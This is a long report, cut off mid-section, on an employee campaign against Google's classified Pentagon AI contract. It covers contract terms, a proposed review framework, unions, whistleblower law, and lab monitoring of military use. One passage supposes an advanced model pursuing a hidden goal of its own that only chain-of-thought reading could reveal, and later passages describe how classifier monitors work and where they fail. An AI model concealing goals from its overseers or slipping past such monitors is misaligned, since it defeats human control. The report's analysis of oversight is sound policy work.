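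The petition was unusual because it went to Dean and not to Pichai. Turner wanted Dean to see that DeepMind staff were behind him and to feel that the problem was his to solve. Turner kept the text private, but The New York Times obtained parts of it. He later regretted asking for protections only for Americans, as Anthropic had, because he thought he had conceded part of what he wanted before any bargaining began.

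Anthropic's lawsuit created the next opportunity. On 9 March more than 30 employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders give a court their views on a case. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* that they filed it hours after Anthropic sued. The signers supported Anthropic's technical and policy concerns and argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

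Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, put the brief together. Turner signed it and recruited others, and eight of the 18 signatures from DeepMind came through him. With an organiser's encouragement, he also asked Dean to sign, and Dean agreed. *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that the signers acted in their personal capacities. Press coverage still focused on Dean, and *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) led with his photograph. Turner says that no other Google executive took a public position.

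Microsoft filed a brief in the case, but Google itself stayed out. Turner sent Google's legal department several memos urging the company to file its own brief. He argued that if Google let the threat against Anthropic stand, the government could use the same threat in every later negotiation with Google.

By mid-March, Turner had shown that a researcher with no formal authority could get a top executive to speak publicly while his company stayed silent. But signing a brief about another company's contract was much less risky for Dean than threatening to leave over Google's own.

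### Lunch with Dean and a message to Hassabis

Throughout March, senior managers told Turner not to worry, because leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why. Google had voluntarily given a student protester's information to the immigration authorities, when much less was at stake. It also did a lot of business with the government and was exposed to antitrust action, and its AI principles had become vague. As far as he could tell, the memo persuaded none of the managers.

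His forecast was correct. The managers may have been sincere, but an employee who believed them had no reason to organise during the weeks when organising could still have made a difference.

Turner spent those weeks on a counteroffer. He expected that if Dean threatened to resign, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him, and that a vague answer would produce a contract that only looked better. So he used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that set out contract language and a review body to oversee it. He had specialists in military and surveillance law comment on the draft. He also found several senior employees who signalled that they would take a firm stand if Dean did.

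Turner and Dean met at Google's headquarters in Mountain View on 17 March. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner declines to say what else they discussed.

Because the final contract contains no binding limits, he has since guessed that Dean never threatened to leave. The contract is weak evidence of what happened in private, which only Dean and a few executives know. Dean could have objected without mentioning his job, or he could have threatened to leave and found that Pichai would take the risk.

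Turner then spent a week trying to pass the proposal up through his managers. On 1 April he gave up and messaged Hassabis directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate it. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he asked again a few days later, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited about the proposal but warned that he would not get an answer for months.

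That was too slow. The Pentagon wanted "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts by 8 July, and Google might sign well before then. Turner went back to the two senior people and said he would accept a decision that Hassabis didn't need to see the proposal again, as long as they actually made one. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They read the message but didn't reply, and he never received an assessment.

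He allows that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about. If the policy staff were already helping with the negotiation, for instance, they might not have been free to tell a researcher that it existed or how far it had gone. That would explain their silence, but it would also mean that nobody could usefully assess an employee's proposal during the negotiation, the only time when it mattered.

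A research scientist could message the chief executive of DeepMind directly and get an answer, so access was evidently not the main obstacle. But Hassabis's reply set no deadline and didn't require anyone to report back, so the matter could end simply because two busy people did nothing. Turner did learn that one senior person, whom he doesn't name, was working hard to stop the contract from the inside.

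### The employees' letter and the signing

On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. They objected because harmful uses on a classified network might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in The Next Web). Turner, who signed the letter, puts the eventual number of signers at over 600. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed by name.

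Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he preferred it to having no line at all. His own proposal would have allowed some military uses, such as missile defence.

News of the contract came within hours. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that by Tuesday morning Google had done what the signers had asked it on Monday not to do. Turner dates the news to the 27th and other accounts date it to the 28th, perhaps only because of time zones. Pichai may well have approved the contract before the letter reached him. Either way, the employees published their objection when there was nothing left to negotiate, at least in this round.

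Google's managers had been denying that a deal was likely, and the company did not tell its staff when it signed one. Even Turner, who had followed the matter more closely than almost anyone outside the negotiation, had heard only rumours the weekend before.

### What Google agreed to

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, and Google has not confirmed them. The main permission, "all lawful use", has better support than the rest. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites another source for it, and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the outlet.

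Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the other terms. The parties agree that Google's AI isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, including target selection, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

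The first term is weak because it uses "should not". Contracts normally impose a duty with "shall not" or "may not", whereas "should not" expresses what the parties think is proper, so the legal experts who spoke to Nolan found no enforceable duty in it. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. A government lawyer could argue that mass surveillance of Americans is acceptable if somebody supervises it.

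The comparison with OpenAI's contract, as amended in March, shows why lawyers considered Google's the more permissive of the two.

| Subject | Google, April 2026 | OpenAI, after the March rewording |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it, consistent with applicable laws |
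| Autonomous weapons | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" |
| Company staff on site | None reported | Cleared engineers, whose powers are secret |

Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who had welcomed OpenAI's new wording, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have given at least "some kind of contractual guarantee" against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He found no such guarantee in Google's deal, and saw nothing in OpenAI's text like Google's duty to change its filters. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI policy at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

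Bullock added that outsiders had seen a smaller part of OpenAI's contract, so unseen clauses might undermine the assurances. Google's sentence on weapons arguably covers more than OpenAI's because it doesn't depend on what the law or Pentagon policy requires, but that is little use if the Pentagon has no duty to follow it.

The duty to adjust filters probably matters most to the safety researchers who design those filters. If Bullock reads that duty correctly, researchers at Google could have to dismantle their own work on request.

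Turner also raises a concern about the models themselves. He thinks that any credible case for the safety of an advanced Gemini model would rely heavily on people reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. That text might reveal that the model was pursuing some goal of its own. Google's staff can't read it on an isolated military network, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to read it. Someone who worries about AI systems escaping human control would therefore have a reason to object even if they had no view on surveillance or war.

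### Whether the campaign made the Pentagon hesitate

Turner claims one effect on the government, writing that he "may have increased the Pentagon's hesitation around the deal". He writes elsewhere that the negotiations hit a snag partly because of the court brief. His evidence is a New York Times report of 18 March, titled "Google Sits Pretty as A.I. Rivals Compete for Pentagon Favor".

The report partly supports him. Two people familiar with the talks told the newspaper that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google, because it had dropped the Maven contract in 2018. A former official said the brief had added to these concerns by reminding people of the old protests. Some in the administration worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

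The reluctance dated from Maven, and the brief increased it somewhat. Turner was responsible for only part of that increase, since Protect Democracy organised the brief and other people recruited most of the signers. His most valuable contribution was probably getting Dean to sign, although Dean had already spoken out on X against autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, and might have signed if someone else had asked.

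Other reports from the same days suggest that the most influential officials were not hesitating much. On 10 March, the day after the brief, Emil Michael announced that Google's AI agents would become available to the Pentagon's workforce of three million. Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) quotes him as saying they would start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". He said talks with Google about classified use were under way. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported that Google was quietly expanding its Pentagon work while its two rivals argued in public. Michael was the Pentagon's main negotiator, so his view probably mattered more than that of the unnamed doubters.

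Google signed the contract about six weeks after the New York Times report, so the campaign slowed the Pentagon down by weeks at most, if at all.

It isn't obvious that the hesitation helped, either. The officials in the report doubted whether Google would be a reliable supplier, but they had no reported doubts about the uses that worried Turner. An official who fears that a company will back out under pressure from its staff has a reason to demand terms that leave the company less control, such as clauses that deny it a veto and oblige it to change its filters. Nobody has reported that those clauses came about this way, but it is at least as plausible as nervous officials offering Google better terms.

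The report is better evidence for the long-term influence of the Maven protesters. Some Pentagon officials still held the protest against Google eight years after the protesters won, even though the company had fired staff, rewritten its principles and returned to defence work.

### Google's side, and the limits of one account

Google defends the contract as ordinary and responsible business. It told Reuters that it was providing "API access to our commercial models" on industry-standard terms. With API access, the customer's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. Google also said it remained committed to a government and industry "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reports that a spokeswoman, Jenn Crider,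 said Google was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Staff received a memo to the same effect.

Turner thinks the phrase "API access" is misleading because it suggests that requests travel to Google, where someone could check them. He guesses that Google instead places servers inside the government's isolated network. Google does sell an air-gapped appliance that runs without any outside connection, which fits his guess. The company's claim to follow industry standards is accurate, because by then Anthropic was the only large lab that had refused such terms, but it doesn't address the complaint that the standard is too low.

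Hassabis's general defence is that he can do more good by having a say in decisions and that democracies need companies like his to work with them. By Turner's own account, his part in this episode looks unremarkable. He answered a junior colleague's message, which he had no obligation to do, and sent a long legal document to the people whose job was to assess it. He may also have argued with Pichai about the terms in private. Turner judges him by the resulting contract, and outsiders have little else to judge him by.

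Several parts of Turner's story have independent support. The brief and its signers are on the public record, journalists saw the employees' letter, and The New York Times reported on the petition. Turner is the only source for the managers' assurances, the lunch and the silence of the policy staff. The other people in those conversations have not given their versions, and some may remember politely refusing him rather than ignoring him. He was also angry, as he acknowledges, and had relied heavily on people who then disappointed him.

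In his favour, he published a dated sequence of events that his former colleagues could contradict, and he included unflattering details, such as his mistake over the petition's demands. He says he avoided the press throughout the campaign, even off the record. He also credits Google where this weakens his case. When he learned that an ethics review had preceded the company's withdrawal from the drone contest, he wrote that Google evidently had a review process that could stop some projects. He objected that reviewers can't weigh the harms of a contract that allows every lawful purpose, since they don't know what those purposes will be.

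Turner's theory was never properly tested. He believed that one irreplaceable person could stop the contract by threatening to leave, but as far as anyone knows, that person made no such threat, so we can't tell from the outcome whether it would have worked. The plan did have a practical weakness, though, because people become irreplaceable at a company partly by spending decades there, and in that time they acquire reasons not to threaten it.

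### Who left afterwards

Turner left Google on 9 June without another job. He knew of only one other person who had resigned over the contract, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security. Mayrhofer sent colleagues a letter saying Google's management had lost its moral compass. TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* reports that he called his resignation "unavoidable" after the decision on classified work. His notice was due to end in August.

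About a thousand people had signed the letter against classified contracts by then, but there were only two known resignations. Most signers presumably disliked the contract but not enough to give up their jobs, or thought, like Hassabis, that they would do more good by staying. An executive would have concluded from those figures that many staff were unlikely to quit in protest.

Jeff Dean's departure in August was a far greater loss. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, but that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. Nobody has stated a link since. Dean had other possible reasons to leave, including the company he was about to found with Google's investment, and DeepMind was having a hard year. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) lists delayed models, the loss of prominent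 researchers and the public fight over defence contracts among DeepMind's troubles. By leaving, Dean lost the leverage that Turner had hoped he would use, and Google kept the contract.

Sofia Liguori resigned in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing power through the electricity grid more efficiently. In April she told Bloomberg that the company encouraged worried staff to trust leadership, but that "it's all left very broad". Biddle reports that she stopped work the day after the news of the contract, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer expected the technology to have a net positive impact on society.

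Google has not announced any change to the contract in response to these departures. The later ones may still influence the next negotiation, particularly if they make it harder for Google to recruit, but employees who have left can no longer pressure the company by threatening to resign.

### The level of influence reached

Turner wanted Google to refuse the Pentagon's terms (level 4 on the scale used here), or at least to accept a review body with some power over contracts (level 3). He barely reached level 1. Leadership received his proposal and asked for an assessment, but never got one.

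The "should not be used for" sentence might count as level 2, a change in the wording, if employees had obtained it. But it closely matches the consensus that Google's spokespeople cite in public, and the company had its own reasons to want such a sentence. Turner would have liked to claim a concession, but he regards the sentence as lip service.

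## Review boards, unions and legal protection for staff who object

Alex Turner could message Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis directly, but neither had to act on his messages. A formal procedure would have obliged someone at Google to read his objection, answer it by a fixed date and keep a record of the answer. A company might adopt such a procedure voluntarily, as Turner proposed, or a union might negotiate one. The law gives staff a few further rights, mostly when they report something illegal.

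### The two standards in Turner's Framework

Turner has published a general version of the 25-page proposal that Google's policy staff never assessed. His Red Line and Oversight Framework is meant for any company that sells both AI and cloud services. It sets two limits on use, which he calls standards, and proposes a board of senior staff, the Review Body, to check contracts against them.

Under the first standard, on the use of force, the company would keep its AI out of any system that selects and attacks targets unless a person properly controls each attack. That person must be identifiable and accountable, and must form an independent judgement. An officer who has to approve a new target every few seconds would not count, because Turner excludes systems that work too fast for anyone to evaluate their recommendations. The standard also covers police work and non-lethal force. It exempts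 automatic defences against incoming missiles, as well as logistics and intelligence analysis that only supports a human decision.

The second standard forbids using the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people investigators had no specific reason to suspect. Data bought from brokers counts as bulk data, and Americans keep their protection when an agency picks up their messages while spying on a foreigner. Critics had found OpenAI's contract weak on both points. Analyzing an individual American, or anyone on US soil, would need a judge's approval. The rules for people abroad are looser, which Turner concedes is for political rather than moral reasons.

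The company could supply its AI for these sensitive uses only where it can still monitor and suspend the service, either in its own cloud or in a customer's data centre that stays connected to it. On an isolated network, it could supply only models built for a single task, such as translation, with their other abilities removed as far as possible and a licence that expires after 12 months.

### Who sits on the Review Body

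The chief scientist would appoint seven members. Four would come from AI research, two from the teams that handle government business, and one from outside AI, such as a lawyer specialising in armed conflict. Members would spend at least a fifth of their time on the work, with support from at least four full-time staff. DeepMind's original ethics board met once, so these provisions on hours and budgets may matter as much as the standards.

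The four researchers are a majority of the seven-member board, so if they all agree, they can issue a finding against a contract even if every other member disagrees. If one of them dissents, the other three need a vote from the independent member or someone from the government business.

Members from the government business must withdraw from decisions on any contract their own team arranged. If both withdraw, five people vote, and three votes are enough if Turner means a majority of those voting, which he doesn't specify. The researchers could then lose one of their own votes and still win.

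But recusals make it harder for the Review Body to send findings to the company's board of directors. It can send an overridden finding to a board committee only with six of seven votes, or five if the finding concerns the use of force. With two members recused, only five can vote, so the rules, read literally, would keep every surveillance finding from the directors and require all five votes for a finding on force. Turner could fix this by setting the thresholds as a share of the members taking part. He has said he included the route to the directors as something Google could bargain away, so he may not mind losing it.

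### A classified contract, step by step

Suppose a defence ministry wants to run a lab's main model on an isolated classified network for any lawful use. The draft contract resembles Google's real one, including what The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* calls its "advisory guardrails". Under the Framework, the draft would go through these steps.

| Step | What happens | Time allowed | Possible effect |
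|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A research member decides whether the contract might touch either standard. "Any lawful use" touches both, so it needs review before signing. | Not stated | A plain translation contract could go ahead at once |
| Documents | The sales team hands over the terms. The company asks the ministry for the legal memos that explain why its intended uses are lawful. | The clock starts when the Review Body confirms it has everything | Delay, if the ministry refuses |
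| Review | Both members from the government business withdraw. Members with security clearances read the secret details and give the others an unclassified summary. | Ten business days, or twenty with a written hold | Delay |
| Finding | At least three of the remaining five find the contract non-compliant, because it puts a general-purpose model where the company can't monitor it. | Two business days to tell the chief scientist | Pressure to renegotiate |
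| Decision | The chief scientist lets the contract proceed or passes it to the chief executive, who can order changes or override the finding in writing. | Two business days for the chief scientist; no limit for the chief executive | Changed, declined or signed anyway |
| Record | The Review Body can repeat its objection by majority vote. The override goes into an annual count that all AI staff see. | Up to a year | Staff learn that an override happened |

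The fixed periods add up to 24 business days, or nearly five weeks. That is long given that OpenAI agreed a framework within 24 hours, but Google's negotiation lasted at least two months, so a review of this length could have fitted inside it.

The Review Body has the most power to delay at the document stage, because its members decide what counts as a complete file. If the ministry won't share its legal memos, the members can decline to start the review period. The override rules apply only to findings, so it is unclear how an executive would end that delay without breaking the procedure.

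The ministry might agree to use a connected data centre for work that involves targets or personal data, and keep the isolated network for translation and maintenance. It might also agree to change "should not" in the draft contract to a binding "shall not". If it refuses every change, the chief executive can write an explanation and sign.

Engineers assigned to that contract could then ask whether it complied. They would learn that it did not, which standard it failed and whether the chief scientist or the chief executive had overridden the finding. The company could not require them to keep working on it. Everyone else would see only a count in the annual report, perhaps "one finding overridden by the chief executive", with no contract named.

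### How well the design would hold up

Turner deliberately gave the Review Body no power to block a contract. He expected resistance from Google's cloud business, so he gave that business two seats, kept delays short and left the final decision with leadership. His theory is that executives will sign fewer bad contracts if they have to explain them in writing and their researchers can count the overrides. He also offers executives a selfish reason to agree, which is that written reviews might help the company show it had taken care. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against the contractor CACI over torture at Abu Ghraib, even though CACI had argued that it was working under government direction. No court has applied similar reasoning to an AI supplier.

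The members have one veto, over any move by the company to remove the monitoring, logging and suspension tools it uses to detect violations. In the example above, however, this veto is nearly useless, because the company has no monitoring on the isolated network that the chief executive approved.

The four researchers could also delay new contracts that need full review for up to a month by resigning together, though Turner may not have intended this. If the number of members falls below four, those contracts must all wait until the chief scientist fills the seats, which should take no more than 30 days. Any member who resigns over the handling of a finding may tell all AI staff the general reason without asking permission.

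Dependence on one executive is a more serious weakness. Turner made the chief scientist responsible for appointments because he was counting on Dean. He replies that the design requires trust in this one person only until the seats are filled, after which the rules take over. If the chief scientist leaves, the chair of the Review Body inherits the power to appoint. Had Google adopted the Framework in April, this rule would have applied when Dean left in August. The chair could have kept the board going without Dean, but Turner doesn't explain whether the power would ever return to a new chief scientist. Google's executives might well have refused to create a board that could end up choosing its own members.

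A hostile chief scientist could also weaken the board by replacing its members. He can remove a member during a term by giving the other members a written reason, then appoint someone more agreeable. The company must give all AI staff 30 days' notice, including any unresolved findings, before it dissolves the board, cuts its budget or leaves seats empty. Replacing members one at a time need not trigger that notice unless the remaining members decide it amounts to sabotage.

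Even if the board survives, staff may not react to an override. More than 600 Google employees signed the letter against classified work, but only two are known to have resigned over the contract by June. Staff would have less to organise around than they did with Project Maven, because they would see only a number in an annual report, not what the company is helping to do. The report may also come eleven months after the contract is signed. Turner replies that a senior person involved in the decision faces the same pressure to give in and leaves no record. The comparison supports him, because staff would learn more from even a late count than they did from Google in April, when it signed the contract without announcing it to them.

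### Reviews that companies already run

Google evidently reviews some military work before committing to it. Bloomberg saw records of the ethics review that preceded Google's withdrawal from the drone contest, but employees don't know who sat on it, what test they applied or how often leadership ignores such reviews. Turner's proposal would share this information within the company. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later because thousands of employees objected to one of its members. Employees may reject a review board if they have no say in who joins it.

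Microsoft has described its procedures in more detail. After the dispute over Israeli surveillance, it added a channel called Trusted Technology Review to the portal where employees already report misconduct. GeekWire reports that workers can use it to raise concerns about how the company develops and deploys its technology. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also promised to strengthen the review of contracts that need extra human-rights checks before signing. These measures resemble the Framework's reporting channel and early review. Microsoft hasn't promised to tell staff how often leadership overrules the reviewers.

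Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, by contrast, describes its investigation of the Israeli contracts as an internal review directed by lawyers. Companies like this arrangement because it can make the findings legally privileged, which keeps them from people who sue. Turner borrowed the idea and put a company lawyer in every meeting of the Review Body. But the privilege belongs to the company, so members could not publish their own findings. The claim of privilege might also fail, because American courts generally ask whether the main purpose of a discussion was to get legal advice, and a lawyer's presence isn't enough to show that it was.

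OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a model's release. The company has not announced any similar power over government contracts. Sam Altman's planned meeting with his safety teams before the Pentagon deal was at most a consultation.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

A union contract would bind the company, unlike a voluntary framework. In early May 2026, about a week after news of Google's Pentagon contract, staff in Britain asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* reported that DeepMind's UK workers had voted 98 per cent in favour. Fortune (2026) specified that only CWU members at DeepMind had voted.

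The organisers want Google to end military use of its AI, restore its pledge on weapons and create an independent ethics body. They also want the right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. Steinhorn interviewed two organisers on condition of anonymity and found that the drive began largely with concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology. One had joined because they worried more generally about AI's usefulness to authoritarian governments, among which they counted the United States.

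Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on 12 November the two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, quotes a CWU officer who accused Google of "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google spokesman said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff both for and against a union.

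At the start of December, Steinhorn said the vote was coming soon, but there was no result yet. She says the unions would represent 1,200 employees, while WIRED reports about 1,000. The vote needs only a simple majority of those voting, but the organisers hope more than half the office will take part.

A new law that gives unions access to workplaces has made recruiting somewhat easier. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google will let the union Prospect into its British offices under the law. Prospect isn't one of the two unions behind the DeepMind application.

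Winning the ballot might not give staff what they most want, a say in which contracts DeepMind takes. The company argues that the unions could bargain only over pay, hours and holiday. Those are the only subjects on which British law requires an employer to negotiate after losing a recognition ballot, though the employer can agree to discuss others.

The demand for a right to refuse probably has the best chance, since it can be written as a term of employment. In Britain a lawful strike has to concern matters such as working terms or the allocation of work. If negotiations fail, a strike over whether an engineer can be made to work on a weapons project would therefore be easier to defend than one over Google's choice of customers, which would invite a legal challenge.

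Even a right to refuse might not stop a contract, since the model already exists and Google sells it to the Pentagon from the United States. Sofia Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that models such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the labs couldn't withstand a strike, though she said staff were not close to one. Her argument is plausible for a long strike by people who are hard to replace, but much weaker if only a few individuals decline a particular task.

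### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking or serious danger to an approved recipient. If a contract permits "any lawful use", an employee who objects to one of those uses often has no violation to report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, is the most specific law for AI companies. It bars frontier labs from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Many safety researchers should qualify, but an engineer who installs the model for a military customer may not. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.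 The largest labs must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

Under the Act, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition expressly excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". If a researcher warned that her company's model might help kill hundreds of people in a lawful air strike, this part of the Act would not protect her.

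An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers more employees. It protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law to the authorities or a superior, and anyone who refuses to take part in one. A researcher in San Francisco could rely on it if she reasonably believed that officials were using a model for illegal surveillance, but not if she only thought the surveillance should be illegal.

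The main federal protection for employees of defence contractors is section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code. It protects employees who report lawbreaking connected with a defence contract, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to members of Congress, an inspector general, officials who oversee the contract, or people in their own company whose job is to investigate, but the statute does not list newspapers. It defines abuse of authority as arbitrary conduct inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or with the contract, a definition that a lawful military operation is unlikely to meet. The statute refers to contracts and grants, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover a prototype "other transaction" agreement of the kind OpenAI signed in 2025.

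As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap in legal protection. The bill would protect employees who report that a company has failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no law was broken. An objection to autonomous weapons might be protected if it was based on evidence that the model was unreliable.

Employees with a religious objection have separate legal protection. In 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that Indiana could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who had left his job after his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. Federal employment law also requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious beliefs, which can include deeply held moral ones. At most, such an accommodation would move the individual to other work, and the company could carry on with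 the contract.

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a threat to anyone's health or safety, in Britain or abroad. The health and safety category gives a DeepMind employee in London a better argument than her Californian colleague has, because a lawful use of force can endanger people. No tribunal is known to have applied that category to a lawful military use of AI. She would also need to disclose facts, such as test results showing that a model misidentifies targets, and not just her opinion that Google should not work for armies. Disclosures to the press are harder to justify under the Act than disclosures to an employer or a regulator.

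### How secrecy limits disclosure

Liguori revealed a clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred researchers from making negative comments about the company for life, and said she had found nothing so restrictive at any other frontier lab. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports growing frustration among London staff over these restrictions. According to Steinhorn, the company now intends to amend the clause for existing contracts. Such a clause could never lawfully have prevented a protected disclosure in Britain, but an employee would have had to be confident that a tribunal would agree her disclosure was protected.

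Government secrecy is much harder to get around. In the United States, cleared staff who give classified information to a journalist risk prosecution, whatever they have discovered. They can take it to an inspector general or the appropriate committee of Congress, provided the recipients have clearance. The Pentagon's contractor statute does not cover disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies, and the other rules that do cover them provide narrower channels. Staff can also lose their clearance, and courts rarely review the government's reasons for revoking it.

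British law is similarly strict. A disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989, which has no public-interest defence, applies to government contractors as well as officials.

Most lab employees have no clearance and will never see the classified material, so they have nothing specific to report. Under Turner's Framework, the two or three cleared members of the Review Body would read it and tell their colleagues only whether the deployment met the standard, with reasons that reveal no secrets. He argues that the government has no authority to classify this verdict because it is the company's own opinion of its product. Officials might disagree, so he would give members an outside lawyer and let them stay silent if the lawyer found a real legal risk, but a cautious lawyer could easily find one in the cases that matter most.

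## Whether staff can detect misuse and get a contract terminated

Secrecy rules keep most employees from telling the public about misuse on a classified network. They could still stop it from inside if their company found out and withdrew its models. OpenAI defended its Pentagon deal by arguing that its own people would be close enough to see how the military used the models, and that the company could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

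If staff can detect misuse, they have a check on use after signing (level 3 on the scale used here) and might get a contract ended (level 4). But someone at the company has to see the misuse and recognise it as a breach, and secrecy rules have to let that person report it to leadership. Leadership then has to act, and the contract has to let the company leave.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, with a safety stack over which it keeps "full discretion". The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests and answers. The company says this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff OpenAI would control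 which models it deployed and where. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the agreement "as with any contract" if the government broke the terms, though it didn't expect that to happen.

On paper, this is much more than Anthropic had, since Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or shut its model down. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens.

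Contract records that The Intercept published in September 2026 include an amendment of 27 February that lets OpenAI's engineers work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, and in the units below them. Their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system. They will learn a lot about a command's work this way, but the readable text gives them no right to inspect how the system is used. Any such right is presumably in the "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out.

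The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the companies' agreements on classified networks, which The Intercept was still waiting for, may include one.

### Seeing the use

A classifier can check a request without anyone reading it, but someone at the company still has to find out what it flagged. Anthropic's monitor gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic couldn't read. OpenAI implies that its staff will get the results, but it hasn't explained how results leave a classified network or who receives them.

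Staff's ability to detect misuse also depends on whether anyone stores the customer's requests. Some customers buy AI services with "zero data retention", meaning the supplier stores nothing after the model answers. Critics of the deal assumed the classified service would work this way. OpenAI's account of the deal doesn't mention retention. OpenAI's Boaz Barak called the issue real but said labs had dealt with it before, in their work on biological and cyber risks.

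The Pentagon's size is another difficulty. The Intercept questioned how OpenAI's experts could oversee a department with over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. In a July 2026 letter to Pete Hegseth, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted the Pentagon's own count that more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. ChatGPT wasn't on the department's main AI portal until 31 August, when it joined along with xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

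Suppose, for illustration, that the total was 30 million prompts, or about 200,000 a day. A filter that flagged one prompt in a thousand would produce 200 flags a day. If one prompt in a million was part of a real abuse, and the filter caught all of those, reviewers would find one every five days among about a thousand flags. Barak argues that AI can scale up monitoring just as it can scale up surveillance, and a second model could sort the flags. But a person with a security clearance would still have to judge the hard cases.

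Embedded engineers have the advantage of hearing what the work is for. The 2025 agreements also allowed the Pentagon to brief all four companies on its operational missions and threats. Staff who attend these briefings could understand a strange request far better than a filter could. But the Pentagon chooses what the briefings cover, and an engineer sees only the command where she works.

If a lab sells through another firm, it may see even less of how its model is used. Tillipman notes that when a model reaches the military inside another company's platform, a separate commercial agreement may govern its use in the field. The lab's cleared staff might have rights under one contract while the misuse takes place under the other.

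### Telling surveillance from ordinary data analysis

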